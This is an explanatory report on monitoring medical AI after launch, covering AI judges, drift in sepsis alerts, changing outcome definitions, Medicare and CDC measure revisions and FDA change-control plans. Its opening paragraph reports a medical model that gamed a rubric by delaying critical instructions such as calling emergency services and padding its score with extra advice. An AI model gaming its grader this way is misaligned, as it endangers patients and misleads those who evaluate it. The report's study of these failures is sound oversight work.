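Once developers use a judge's scores to choose a prompt or train a model, they favour whatever scores well, including answers with errors the judge misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a medical model earned points for each item on a rubric. The model learned to delay the most important instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the points with extra advice. On physicians' criteria not used in the training, its answers were less appropriate than before the training.

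In another study they cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge model, but by only 13.1 points according to a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced the rate of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

The usual safeguard is a sealed test set, a collection of cases that the developers keep out of training. But it stops being independent once its results influence what they do next. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on the same 100 sealed cases, and each prompt would produce an acceptable note 80% of the time in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will, by luck, pass about 87 cases. The team chooses that prompt and reports 87%, but its pass rate on new patients will be 80%. The reported figure is too high because the team chose the prompt partly for how well it happened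 to suit the test cases, even though the model wasn't trained on them.

The problem is worse if the team reads the failures and rewrites the prompt to fix them. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that rotating new cases into the set doesn't prevent this by itself, since the new cases can guide revisions too. They recommend comparing each new version with the one it would replace, on cases that were not used to choose the new version. The assessors should not know which version wrote which text or how the judge rated it.

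### Fixed cases and fresh cases

The scribe and the judge can both change after launch, so a hospital needs a way to monitor each. It can check the judge by having the current version periodically regrade a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already graded. Because the notes and the clinicians' grades stay the same, a lasting change in the judge's scores must come from the judge.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this idea on non-medical chatbot answers and summaries. When Li replaced the judge with another model from the same company, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. Li also gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered its scores, making the system under test look worse. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 240 on summaries. To do so, it waited for up to 300 more items after an alarm about the system,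 to check whether scores on the fixed cases had also changed. A team that grades the fixed cases too rarely may blame the system before it learns that the judge has changed.

The fixed cases are deliberately blind to everything else:

| What changes | Judge's scores on fixed cases | Clinicians' review of fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the judge | May change | May disagree with the judge more often |
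| The scribe starts to omit instructions | Stay the same | Finds more omissions |
| The clinic takes on different patients or tasks | Stay the same | Shows whether the judge copes with them |
| Doctors adopt a new guideline | Stay the same | Applies the new guideline, if the reviewers know it |

Only a review of fresh cases can detect the last three. It should include a random sample of notes that the judge passed, since the judge can't refer errors it doesn't detect. Rarer errors require a larger sample. If one in 100 passed notes lacks an emergency instruction, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of these notes, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance.

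Automated monitoring of live use covers current questions but doesn't replace this review. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health answers its monitors flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The models may have improved that much, but a change in the monitors or in what people asked could also have contributed. OpenAI also gives no figure for how many errors the monitors miss.

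Clinicians' judgements vary as well. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues write that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Several clinicians therefore need to grade the same cases independently, without seeing the AI judge's verdict. But of 49 healthcare studies in a review that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, 13 used AI judges without checking them against any human expert, and the rest used a median of three experts.

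## How can one tell a stale measure from a failing model?

Suppose that 30% of a sepsis alert's warnings were correct in its first year, and that only 20% are correct now. The model may have got worse, the patients may be different, or the hospital may be counting sepsis differently. Five checks can usually narrow this down:

1. Look up what changed, and when.
2. Label recent cases under both the old and the new outcome definition.
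3. Rerun the original model on stored cases.
4. Have clinicians read a random sample of charts.
5. Compare the result with a measure that the change could not have affected.

Rotalinti and colleagues suggest a different order: confirm that performance has fallen, then look for changes in the patients or the measurements, and examine the labels last. But it makes sense to examine the labels sooner, because relabelling often takes little more than a database query, and a hospital that suspects the model first may retrain it on labels that nobody has checked.

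### What changed, and when

The hospital needs a dated list of new laboratory tests, code revisions, guidelines and software updates, and of any change in which patients the model scores. With such a list, staff at Vanderbilt would have seen at once why the suicide model's false alarms jumped in February 2021. Rotalinti and colleagues describe abrupt changes, which appear within days or weeks, often after a new guideline or device, and gradual ones, which unfold over perhaps five to ten years. But matching dates don't prove a cause, because a hospital that installs a new records system may change its codes, order forms and model version on the same weekend.

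Some faults are visible before anyone knows patients' outcomes. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* (George, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will visit an emergency department within 30 days, so its accuracy figures arrive at least a month late. In the meantime, the researchers tracked the number of predictions, the average predicted risk, and an index of how far the inputs had moved from the training data. During a 77-day trial, the number of predictions dropped for two weeks and the index spiked. The cause was a broken connection to the hospital's records, not a fault in the model.

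### Labelling the same cases twice

Double scoring means judging the same cases under the old and the new definition. Suppose the hospital does this for its latest 1,000 alerts:

| | Sepsis under new definition | No sepsis under new definition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis under old definition | 190 | 100 | 290 |
| No sepsis under old definition | 10 | 700 | 710 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

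The PPV is 20% under the new definition and 29% under the old one. The ten-point fall since the first year then splits into two parts:

30 − 20 = (30 − 29) + (29 − 20) = 1 + 9

The one-point difference in the first bracket comes from the patients, their care or the model, because both figures use the old definition. The nine-point difference in the second bracket comes from the change in definition, because both figures describe the same alerts.

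The nine-point difference is also more certain than the one-point difference. Its margin of error is only about two points, because the comparison uses the same patients. If the first-year figure comes from another 1,000 alerts, the margin on the one-point difference is about four points, so the PPV under the old definition may have risen by as much as three points or fallen by as much as five. Narrowing that margin to one point would take about 16,000 alerts from each period.

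If the records allow it, the hospital can relabel the first-year alerts too. Suppose 22% of them were correct under the new definition. On that calculation, the definition accounts for eight points, and changes in the patients, their care or the model account for the other two. The two splits differ because the new definition affects the two groups of patients differently, so reporting both is safer.

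A steady PPV can also hide a failing model. Suppose that, under the old definition, sepsis has risen from 5% to 6.3% of patients, while the alert's sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 45% and its false alarm rate among patients without sepsis has not changed. The PPV would fall only from 30% to 29%, because sepsis is more common. The hospital should therefore also double-score some patients without an alert, and split the change in sensitivity the same way.

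The three-way comparison of sepsis definitions by Dutta and colleagues was double scoring on a large scale. They also found no drift in the weekly AUROC over the study period, so a change in the model can't explain the differences between definitions. But they reported each PPV at the threshold that best balanced false positives and false negatives for that definition. A hospital that wants to isolate the effect of a definition should use the same threshold for every definition.

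It should look at which patients changed category as well as how many. *Comparison of sepsis definitions as automated criteria* applied several definitions to a single population and found low agreement between them. In-hospital mortality among the patients identified ranged from 13.6% to 24.1%, depending on the definition.

### When the split fails

Double scoring requires the data that the old definition used. After US hospitals switched to new diagnosis codes in 2015, almost nobody there recorded the old ones. An analyst could translate the new codes back, but the resulting "old" labels would be estimates. A laboratory that replaces its older troponin test has no old-test results for later patients unless it runs both tests on the same blood for a while, as the Scottish researchers did.

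The old data may also still be collected but mean something different. If a new definition of sepsis no longer requires a culture, doctors may order fewer cultures, and the old rule will miss patients it used to count. The PPV under the old definition would then be too low, and the hospital would blame the model for a change in ordering.

The split is also unreliable if the model changed along with the definition, as Epic's did in version 2, or if new diagnosis codes altered its inputs. The first bracket would then include some effects of the new definition. If staff act on the alerts, the hospital also has to correct for events that treatment prevented.

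Rotalinti and colleagues describe working out how much of a decline each kind of drift has caused as an open challenge. Double scoring solves only part of that problem. It lets analysts apply the old labels to new patients, but they still can't separate a change in the patients from a change in the model, because they can't bring back the earlier patients.

### Rerunning the original model

To find out whether the software has changed, the hospital can run stored cases from the first year through the current system. If the scores differ from the originals, somebody has altered the model, its settings or the code that prepares its inputs. If they match, the hospital still has the same model, though it may suit today's patients badly. The test also wouldn't detect a broken live feed, because the stored cases don't pass through it.

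Hospitals don't always keep the model inputs that this check requires. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) report in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* that they had trouble retrieving the inputs to a model they were running in Amsterdam. The Epic module that hosted the model did not store them by default, to protect patients' privacy.

The fault may also lie in how a hospital extracts its data. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) examines a University of Michigan model that predicts *C. difficile* infections. The model had an AUROC of 0.778 on 2019–20 records from a research database, and 0.767 when it ran live on 26,864 hospital stays in 2020–21. The researchers later also extracted the 2020–21 stays from the research database. Any difference between the live and research-database versions of those stays had to come from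 the data systems. If results within the research database differed between the two years, the cause had to be the patients or their care.

Most of the performance gap came from differences between the two data systems. The live system received data within eight hours, while the research database took between a day and a week but held more complete records. Without the second extraction, the hospital might have attributed the gap to the pandemic. The fall in AUROC was small enough to be due to chance, but the average squared error of the predictions rose more clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189.

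### Reading charts

Double scoring measures how much the alert's apparent accuracy depends on the definition, but clinicians have to read charts to find out which definition is better. In the sepsis example, the most informative charts are those of the 100 patients who count as septic only under the old definition. If reviewers conclude that most of them had sepsis, the new labels are worse than the old. If few of them did, the alert was never as accurate as its first-year figure suggested.

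A random sample of all patients, including those without an alert, can reveal errors that both definitions share. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise analysing it separately from any sample of high-risk cases, because combining the two would distort the error rate. The random sample must also be large. If Dutta and colleagues drew the 35 records they checked from all encounters, they would have expected only about one case of sepsis. Even if all 35 labels were right, the true error rate could be as high as 8%.

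The reviewers should not see the model's score. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

### A measure the change could not have affected

Death rates can help tell the two apart, because a new definition of sepsis does not change who dies. Suppose that 12% of patients with an alert died within 30 days in the first year, and 12% do now. The alert is probably still flagging patients who are about as sick as before, which suggests that the fall in PPV came from the labels. If the death rate had halved, the alert might be flagging healthier patients, or treatment might have improved. A general improvement in care would probably also lower the death rate among patients without an alert.

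One can also compare the hospital with another that uses the same model but has not adopted the new definition. If the PPV fell there in the same month, the definition is unlikely to be the main cause. Any second measure used as a check must be independent of the new definition. A count of sepsis diagnoses on hospital bills would be unsuitable, because doctors and coders may follow the new definition when they record them.

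### What routine monitoring can detect

A hospital needs a routine alarm to prompt these checks. One option is a control chart, which plots a measure over time between limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. Schinkel and colleagues used control charts to monitor their Amsterdam model, which predicts whether a blood culture will be positive. The model scored 3,035 emergency visits between October 2021 and September 2022, without physicians seeing the results.

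The monthly AUROC averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, but it never crossed its limits. The share of cultures that were positive averaged 13.4% and also stayed within its limits. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell below its limits, which the researchers attribute largely to changes in COVID-19 care. The charts showed a change in the patients but no effect on the model's performance.

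This is only weak evidence that the model was stable. The hospital had about 34 positive cultures a month, which gives a monthly AUROC a standard error of about 0.05. Limits three standard errors from the average would be near 0.63 and 0.93, so the model could have become much worse in any one month without triggering an alarm. The researchers also acknowledge that a year is a short follow-up.

Charting how often the outcome occurs is probably the simplest way to notice that its definition has changed, since a new definition usually changes the number of cases. The chart will not reveal the change if the new definition adds as many cases as it removes.

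Frequent checks cause false alarms unless the method accounts for the repetition. Li applied an ordinary 5% significance test to a rolling window of an AI judge's scores, repeating the test whenever a new score arrived. The test raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Cumulative sum charts can avoid this problem, and Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using them to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge.

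The falling admissions in Amsterdam also illustrate why Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to test for changes in data and in performance separately. They write the two starting assumptions, which the monitoring data may lead a hospital to reject, as:

Data: p₀ = p₁

Performance: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

Here p is the distribution of the data and M is the performance metric, at launch (0) and now (1). The hospital sets τ, the largest acceptable drop, on clinical grounds. Rejecting the first assumption means the data have changed, and rejecting the second means performance has fallen by more than τ.

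The result of the performance test depends on the labels. Suppose τ is five points in the sepsis example. The PPV has dropped by ten points with the new labels, which exceeds τ, but by only one point with the old labels. A hospital that runs the test on both sets of labels can tell whether its alarm depends on the definition.

Dolin and colleagues also describe a test that compares the inputs of patients who had the outcome at launch with those of patients who have it now, and does the same for patients without the outcome. If the disease has simply become more common, each group should look the same as before. A narrower definition of the outcome would change who is in each group, but so would a real change in the disease. They leave changes in the meaning of labels to future work, so their tests do not replace double scoring.

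### Why monitoring without labels misses a new definition

Because labels can arrive late, some monitoring methods don't use them. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method on a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The method compares the model's outputs for two groups of patients, such as earlier and later ones, and raises an alarm if the distributions differ by more than chance would explain.

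At one hospital, the detector found changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests, which doctors use to look for heart failure and blood clots. These changes mattered, since the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The detector found no shift for the COVID-19 period as a whole, but it found one in April 2020 when the researchers examined 14 days at a time. A hospital may therefore miss a brief disruption if the window is too long.

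The detector found no shift after two hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin tests in February 2015. The detector did not fail for this model, because a new blood test does not change who has died. But the same switch would change the labels for a model that predicts heart attacks, as the Scottish trial showed, and a detector that used only the model's outputs could miss that change.

Better statistics would not help a detector without labels respond to a new outcome definition. The detector has only the inputs, X, and the scores that the model calculates from them. A new definition by itself changes only the labels, y, so the detector receives the same data as before. In the sepsis example, the hospital would get the same 1,000 alerts whether 290 or 200 of them counted as correct. The detector can respond only if something else changes too, such as the tests doctors order or the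 diagnosis codes that the model uses as inputs.

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports a shift in the data that caused no meaningful loss of performance, and proposes also tracking the model's confidence in its own answers. This could reduce needless alarms, but confidence, like a shift in the data, doesn't depend on the recorded labels.

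Comparing a model's scores with the labels can still give a hospital a clue. Dolin and colleagues describe a method that estimates how common the outcome has become from the model's scores and its known error rates. If that estimate stays level while recorded cases fall by a third, a change in the outcome's definition is a likely explanation.

### Deciding how serious a change is

Rotalinti and colleagues propose judging a change by its speed, size, cause and impact. Size has no universal unit and could be measured as a drop in AUROC, a calibration error, or the number of patients who would get different treatment. They recommend setting warning and action thresholds in advance and revising them as the consequences become clearer.

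Impact includes harm to patients, legal duties, data protection, the hospital's workload and fairness between groups. An average can hide unfairness. In the cancer study, George and colleagues found that AUROC fell by 0.04 overall between testing and live use, but by 0.10 among Hispanic patients.

Rotalinti and colleagues say that a sudden, large change in a system that diagnoses or triages patients may justify suspending it, while a slow, small change in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration. They also recommend investigating unexpected improvements. These can occur without any change to the model, as in Massachusetts, where switching the sepsis definition from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1 raised a model's AUROC.

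Relabelling caused nine of the ten points of decline in the sepsis alert's PPV, and nurses are getting much the same warnings as before. The decline would still look like an emergency on size and speed alone, because it was large and, if it came with the new definition, sudden. Rotalinti and colleagues write that a sudden, large change caused by a new guideline would probably lead to a model update whatever the root cause. Here, an update would be premature until clinicians have read enough charts to judge whether the new definition is better.

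Suspending a system can also do harm. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that disabling an AI judge that blocks unsafe text may remove a safeguard, and they advise verifying the fallback before release. If the hospital switched off the sepsis alert, it would lose the 190 of every 1,000 warnings that are correct under both definitions.

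## How do monitoring programmes revise an outcome definition?

A hospital that decides its definition of sepsis is outdated has to choose a new one, test it, set a start date and tell everyone who uses the results. National and international health programmes have revised their measures this way for decades, and several publish their procedures.

### A new definition of influenza

Doctors in many countries report patients with *influenza-like illness*, which lets health agencies follow each flu season and choose patients to test for the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) defined the illness in 1999 and revised its definition in 2011. Fitzner, Qasmieh and colleagues, many of whom worked for WHO, describe how the definition was revised in *Revision of clinical case definitions* (2017).

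The 2009–10 influenza pandemic prompted WHO to revise its influenza case definition. Countries were using different definitions, which made it hard to compare the pandemic's severity between them. In a 2010 survey, only 31 of 105 countries said they used WHO's definition. Several studies had also concluded that this definition counted too many people who did not have influenza.

At a 2011 consultation, WHO listed the purposes of the reports, including announcing the start of the season, tracking its severity and supplying viruses for vaccines. It also reviewed research on which symptoms best predict a positive test, and took advice from specialists who ran influenza surveillance.

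The 1999 definition missed about 40% of people with influenza, a sensitivity of about 60%. Fitzner and colleagues put its specificity, the share of people without influenza whom it correctly excluded, at 60% to 90% during flu seasons and the pandemic, but as low as 0% when little virus was circulating. The 0% figure looks more like a positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people meeting the definition who have influenza. PPV depends on how common influenza is. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 75% all year, it would be about 50% when 30% of patients with a respiratory illness have influenza, but about 5% when 2% do.

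WHO made four changes:

| 1999 | 2011 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cough or sore throat | Cough | People with a sore throat were less likely to have influenza, and doctors find it hard to assess in infants |
| Sudden fever above 38°C | Acute respiratory illness with a measured fever of 38°C or more | Some clinicians round slightly higher temperatures down to 38°C |
| No other diagnosis | Dropped | It excluded people with asthma or heart failure, which can affect the risk of influenza |
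| No time limit | Onset within the past 10 days | It separates a new illness from an old one |

WHO first proposed a limit of seven days since the illness began. It chose ten to match a new definition for patients ill enough to need hospital care. Such patients were no less likely to test positive if they arrived seven to ten days into their illness, though some of the evidence for this was unpublished. The hospital definition also accepts a history of fever, since patients may have taken drugs that lower their temperature.

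WHO finalised both definitions in late 2011, and researchers did much of the testing afterwards. The new definition of influenza-like illness was more specific than three alternatives from Europe, the US and Taiwan. Fitzner and colleagues say the new definitions capture more cases without losing specificity, but some of the studies they cite don't support this. Among hospital patients in rural India, accepting a history of fever raised sensitivity but lowered specificity. In Kenya, the hospital definition was more sensitive but less specific than a definition of pneumonia for children under five.

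Countries may use a broader definition than WHO's, as long as it includes everyone who meets WHO's. If they also record each symptom, they can still count the cases that meet the WHO definition.

### How Medicare changes a quality measure

Medicare's procedure is slower and more formal, partly because hospitals' income depends on the results. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, cuts a hospital's annual payment increase by a quarter if the hospital fails to submit data to the CMS reporting programme. Its purchasing programme moves about $1.9 billion a year between hospitals according to their scores.

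HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary by an association for healthcare finance staff, covers the latest yearly round. The law requires CMS to publish the measures it is considering. A committee convened by the research organisation Battelle then votes on whether to recommend them. In this round, the committee met in January 2026, and CMS published its proposals for comment in April and issued the final rule on 31 July. The fiscal year began on 1 October, but most changes to measures start later.

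CMS distinguishes substantive changes from technical ones, and substantive changes go through the full process. For example, CMS is widening five measures of deaths within 30 days to include patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, and basing them on two years of data instead of three. In *AHA Comments on CMS' FY 2027 Inpatient Proposed Payment Rule* (2026), the American Hospital Association, which lobbies for hospitals, objected that CMS had not shown that comparisons between areas with different insurance markets would still be fair. CMS responded to similar concerns about another measure by saying that including these patients makes the results more reliable and complete.

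For technical updates, CMS simply gives notice, as its officials did in Quality Reporting Center's slides for hospitals, *FY 2027 IPPS/LTCH PPS Proposed Rule Overview for Hospital Quality Programs* (2026). But a technical update can still change which patients a measure includes. An earlier one ended the exclusion of patients with COVID-19 from several measures, including the one for deaths after a stroke.

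CMS often introduces a revised measure in the reporting programme years before using it for payment. It keeps track by numbering the versions. Quality Reporting Center (2026) lists these for one measure:

| Fiscal year | Reporting programme | Purchasing programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | Modification 2 | Original |
| 2030–2032 | Not used | Modification 1 |
| 2033 onwards | Not used | Modification 2 |

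Modification 1 counts more kinds of outcome, and Modification 2 adds Medicare Advantage patients and shortens the period. CMS approved Modification 2 in its fiscal year 2026 rule, so the change will take seven years to reach the purchasing programme. Until 2029, a hospital can have two different official results for nominally the same measure.

### When Medicare removes a measure

CMS can remove a measure that is "topped out", meaning that nearly every hospital does well on it. Under its long-standing test, a measure is topped out if the 75th and 90th percentiles of hospitals' scores are statistically indistinguishable and, after CMS sets aside the most extreme scores, the standard deviation is no more than a tenth of the average.

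The second part of the test depends on whether a measure counts successes or failures. CMS scores bypass surgery by survival, and its proposed standards for 2032 include a threshold of 97.7% and a benchmark of 98.5%. The benchmark survival rate is less than 1% higher than the threshold, but the corresponding death rate is about a third lower, at 1.5% instead of 2.3%. If hospitals' rates had a standard deviation of half a percentage point, that would be 0.5% of the average survival rate but 22% of the average death rate. The measure would then meet the second part of the test if it counted survivals but not if it counted deaths.

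CMS also removes measures for other reasons. In April 2026 it proposed to stop measuring COVID-19 vaccination among staff at certain cancer hospitals, because the measure no longer matched clinical guidelines or practice. In the July rule it replaced two measures of whether patients received treatment to prevent blood clots. The single new measure counts clots within 30 days of surgery, adjusted for patients' risk. It is closer to what matters to patients, but it excludes intensive care patients who haven't had surgery, whom one of the old measures covered.

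Hospitals can report the blood clot measure voluntarily from 2028 and must report it from 2030. The voluntary period is a trial run, though the hospitals that take part may not be typical. CMS also tests measures through an "early look", privately showing hospitals their results before any money depends on them. It had proposed to start penalising hospitals for high readmissions after sepsis in fiscal year 2029, after one early look. In the final rule, it postponed the penalties to fiscal year 2030 and added a second early look.

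### From a sepsis checklist to a death rate

SEP-1, the measure that penalised hospitals in Nebraska for saving blood culture bottles, checks whether staff carried out a set of steps on time. CMS revises the measure's details through numbered versions. By May 2026, it had reached version 5.18a, and Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) invited hospitals to a session on what had changed and why.

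Such revisions don't address the main criticism of SEP-1, which is that following the steps may not save lives. *Another study questions SEP-1 bundle*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study in which 56.8% of patients received care that met the measure. They died less often than the other patients, but they also tended to be younger and less ill. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, the gap in deaths was no longer statistically significant. *SEP-1 does not affect mortality, study suggests*, also in Becker's, reports that a review of 17 observational studies found limited evidence of a benefit. These studies can't rule out a benefit, but they give little reason to treat a high SEP-1 score as a sign of fewer deaths.

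CMS has been working on an outcome measure for sepsis since at least 2021. According to CMS (2021), a panel of 17 people, including specialists in critical and emergency care and two representatives of patients and carers, advised on its design. The proposed measure counted deaths within 30 days among patients who arrived with sepsis. Some critics said the measure was outdated and conflicted with the CDC's definition, the Adult Sepsis Event.

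The CDC measure now under discussion does use the Adult Sepsis Event. CDC's *Adult Community-Onset (CO) Sepsis Standardized Mortality Ratio (SMR)* describes how software finds the cases in hospitals' electronic records and counts adults who came in with sepsis and either died in hospital or left for a hospice. The software divides that count by the number a model predicts from patients' age, other illnesses, blood pressure, laboratory results and similar factors.

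Under this measure, a hospital would not fail a case just because staff took no blood culture. A shortage could still distort the result, because the Adult Sepsis Event requires a culture and patients without one would not be counted. The measure counts deaths after discharge only for patients who go to a hospice. Without this rule, a hospital could lower its ratio by sending dying patients to a hospice, but commenters feared that the rule would discourage hospitals from offering hospice care.

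In January 2026, 81% of the committee voted to recommend the measure for the reporting programme, but only 57% supported it for the purchasing programme, too few for a consensus. In April CMS asked for comments on using the measure in the future but did not formally propose adopting it. HFMA reports that many commenters worried about the cost of the new data systems and the lack of a standard national definition of sepsis. Many also wanted CMS to stop using SEP-1, which they considered outdated. Sepsis Alliance, a patient organisation, wants to keep SEP-1 alongside the new measures because it is the only national measure of whether patients get timely sepsis care.

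In its July rule, CMS said only that it would consider the comments. SEP-1 therefore remains in use in late 2026, while hospitals in a CDC pilot test the mortality measure. CMS plans to submit that measure for formal endorsement but has not set a date for adopting it.

The new readmission penalty adds another definition. Two lawyers, Anishchenko and Murphy (2026), note in *HHS's Increasing Focus on Sepsis* that the April proposal relies on the older Sepsis-2 criteria, although many insurers have adopted the stricter Sepsis-3. If CMS later adopts the CDC's mortality measure, it will judge the same hospitals' sepsis care under at least two definitions.

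### A new baseline for hospital infections

The CDC's infection network recently updated the number of infections it expects without changing its rule for what counts as an infection. CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the 2022 HAI Rebaseline Project* explains that the old expectations came from 2015 data and that the network had revised some of its definitions since then. The ratio of observed to expected infections for a recent year therefore compared a count made under current definitions with a prediction based on older ones. With the new baseline, the count and the prediction use much the same definitions, at least until the definitions next change.

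The CDC had planned to update the baseline earlier, but the pandemic delayed the update. The CDC chose 2022 as the new baseline year because national infection rates were back at or near their earlier levels. It accepts that COVID-19 may still have affected some hospitals that year. The models can't adjust for this, because the network records whether patients with an infection had COVID-19 but not whether the other patients did.

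CDC's *2022 NHSN HAI Rebaseline Progress Tracker* divides the rebaseline into six stages. Staff first planned the project and froze the 2022 data, then reviewed research on what makes infections more likely, and then built and checked the models. They included a risk factor in a model only if it had a statistically significant link to infection and improved the model's fit. By December 2025 staff had completed the first three stages and were still adding the models to the software, training users and getting other agencies to adopt the new baseline.

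The first reports on the new baseline appeared in November 2024. The CDC kept the old reports available in a separate folder, and its *NHSN 2022 HAI Rebaseline Fact Sheet* (2024) advises users to choose the baseline that suits their purpose. For example, a hospital might need the 2015 baseline to check progress towards an existing target. The fact sheet also warns against showing ratios from both baselines in one graph, because a reader could mistake the change of model for a change in infections.

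Medicare was still using the 2015 baseline at that time. In April 2026, Quality Reporting Center's *2022 Baseline Healthcare-Associated Infection Measure Results Now Available in Performance Report* (2026) told hospitals that they could see their results on both baselines through at least the 2026 data. In August, Quality Reporting Center's *2022 Baseline HAI Measure Results Now Available in Preview Data* (2026) announced that hospitals could preview their 2025 results on the new baseline before Medicare publishes them. Both notices concern reporting, not payment. Hospitals have had months to compare the two sets of figures, but the new baseline is already about four years old.

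CMS can act faster by suspending a measure instead of revising it. During the pandemic, it decided not to score hospitals on infection data from the second half of 2020 (APIC, *CMS Suppresses NHSN HAI Measures Due to COVID Pandemic*, 2022). This protected hospitals from penalties based on an abnormal period without permanently changing the measure.

### Definitions in hospital AI programmes

In *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe how the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto chooses what its AI models should predict. A clinician has to champion each project, and the outcome must be important, fairly common and measurable in the hospital's records.

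One project aimed to predict which hospitalised heart patients would die or receive a transplant. While exploring the data, the team realised that every transplant patient had first gone on a waiting list, so doctors would already have known that a transplant was likely. The team changed the outcome to death or joining the waiting list. This change was much easier to make during development than it would have been for a model in use, because there were no earlier results to reconcile and no users to inform.

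Before a model goes live, the hospital runs it silently and clinicians decide whether it is good enough. After launch, software checks every night whether the past month's inputs and predictions have shifted from those in the development data. Staff also track AUROC, sensitivity and PPV. Yan and colleagues suggest that clinicians could set a minimum sensitivity or PPV, and the team would adjust the model if it fell below that minimum. But a new outcome definition could lower the PPV below the minimum, as in the earlier sepsis example, and the team might then adjust a model that had hardly changed.

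The Toronto programme already stores its code and settings under version control, so recording the date and wording of a new outcome definition should take little extra work. This is one hospital's account, and it doesn't show how other hospitals or AI registries handle such changes.

Epic's move to Sepsis-3 affected a product that hospitals were already using, but they upgraded at different times. Medicare, by contrast, can set a date on which every hospital switches to a new version of a measure.

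## What do regulators require when a measure changes?

Medical device regulators have no equivalent of Medicare's procedure for replacing an outcome measure. Their rules mostly cover changes to the device and leave its maker to propose how to measure performance. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US each spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from the approval process to real-world use. Regulators will therefore depend more on measures that can go out of date.

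### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

In the US, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Applying each time would be slow for a company that retrains its model every few months. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes listed in it without applying again.

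The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of each change, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The recommendations are not binding, but a maker must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. If the maker departs from the plan, the FDA will generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

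For each change, the protocol sets out the study design, metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria before the maker has any results. If a new version fails a criterion, the maker must record the failure and cannot release the change. The maker can repeat the test only if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Its plan requires a statistically significant reduction and a sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original device's.

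The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with the original device as well as the previous version, because small losses could otherwise add up. If a plan allowed each version to be up to two points less sensitive than the last, five updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass, and the device would end up 7.5 points less sensitive than the original.

The FDA issued a new edition of the guidance in August 2025. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the new edition still includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

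### Can a plan cover a new outcome definition?

The FDA uses the term *reference standard* for the method of deciding each patient's true condition, including how the outcome is defined. In another FDA example, a maker of software that recommends ventilator settings plans to retrain its model for a particular group of patients, but then has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The FDA would require a new application, even though the plan listed the retraining.

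A maker can probably change the reference standard if it says so in advance. The FDA suggests that makers consider whether the standard for updating the model differs from the one behind the original authorisation, which suggests that a different standard is sometimes allowed. A maker of a sepsis alert could therefore propose to retrain its model on labels that use SOFA-2, the revised organ-failure score. It could not propose to retrain on a definition that does not exist yet, because the FDA wants planned changes to be specific and testable.

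The FDA's scheme is poorly suited to a change of measure alone. The FDA's examples of suitable changes are all changes to the device: better performance, new or different inputs, and use in a particular group of patients. The maker will generally have to apply again to alter the acceptance criteria in an authorised plan, though the FDA intends to focus its review on what has changed. This requirement stops a company from switching to an easier test after its model fails, but it also causes delay when the test is wrong.

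A new definition can be easier to handle if the maker's criteria compare the retrained device with the original on the same cases, rather than with a stored figure. Suppose the original had a sensitivity of 80%, and the plan allows a loss of three percentage points. Under a new definition, the original catches 70% of cases and a retrained version catches 74%. The retrained version fails if the maker compares it with the stored 80%, even though it is four points better than the original on the same cases. The FDA's intensive care example uses a stored baseline figure.

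US law can also preserve an old comparator. If a company seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its product with an older device that has a predetermined change control plan, it must use the version the FDA authorised, before any changes made under the plan. The company can compare its product with the updated version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

### What the FDA has asked about monitoring

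A PCCP covers changes that the maker plans. The FDA has also been considering how to detect unplanned changes. In *Request for Comments*, dated 30 September 2025 (Newberger, 2025), it asked the public how to measure AI devices in real use.

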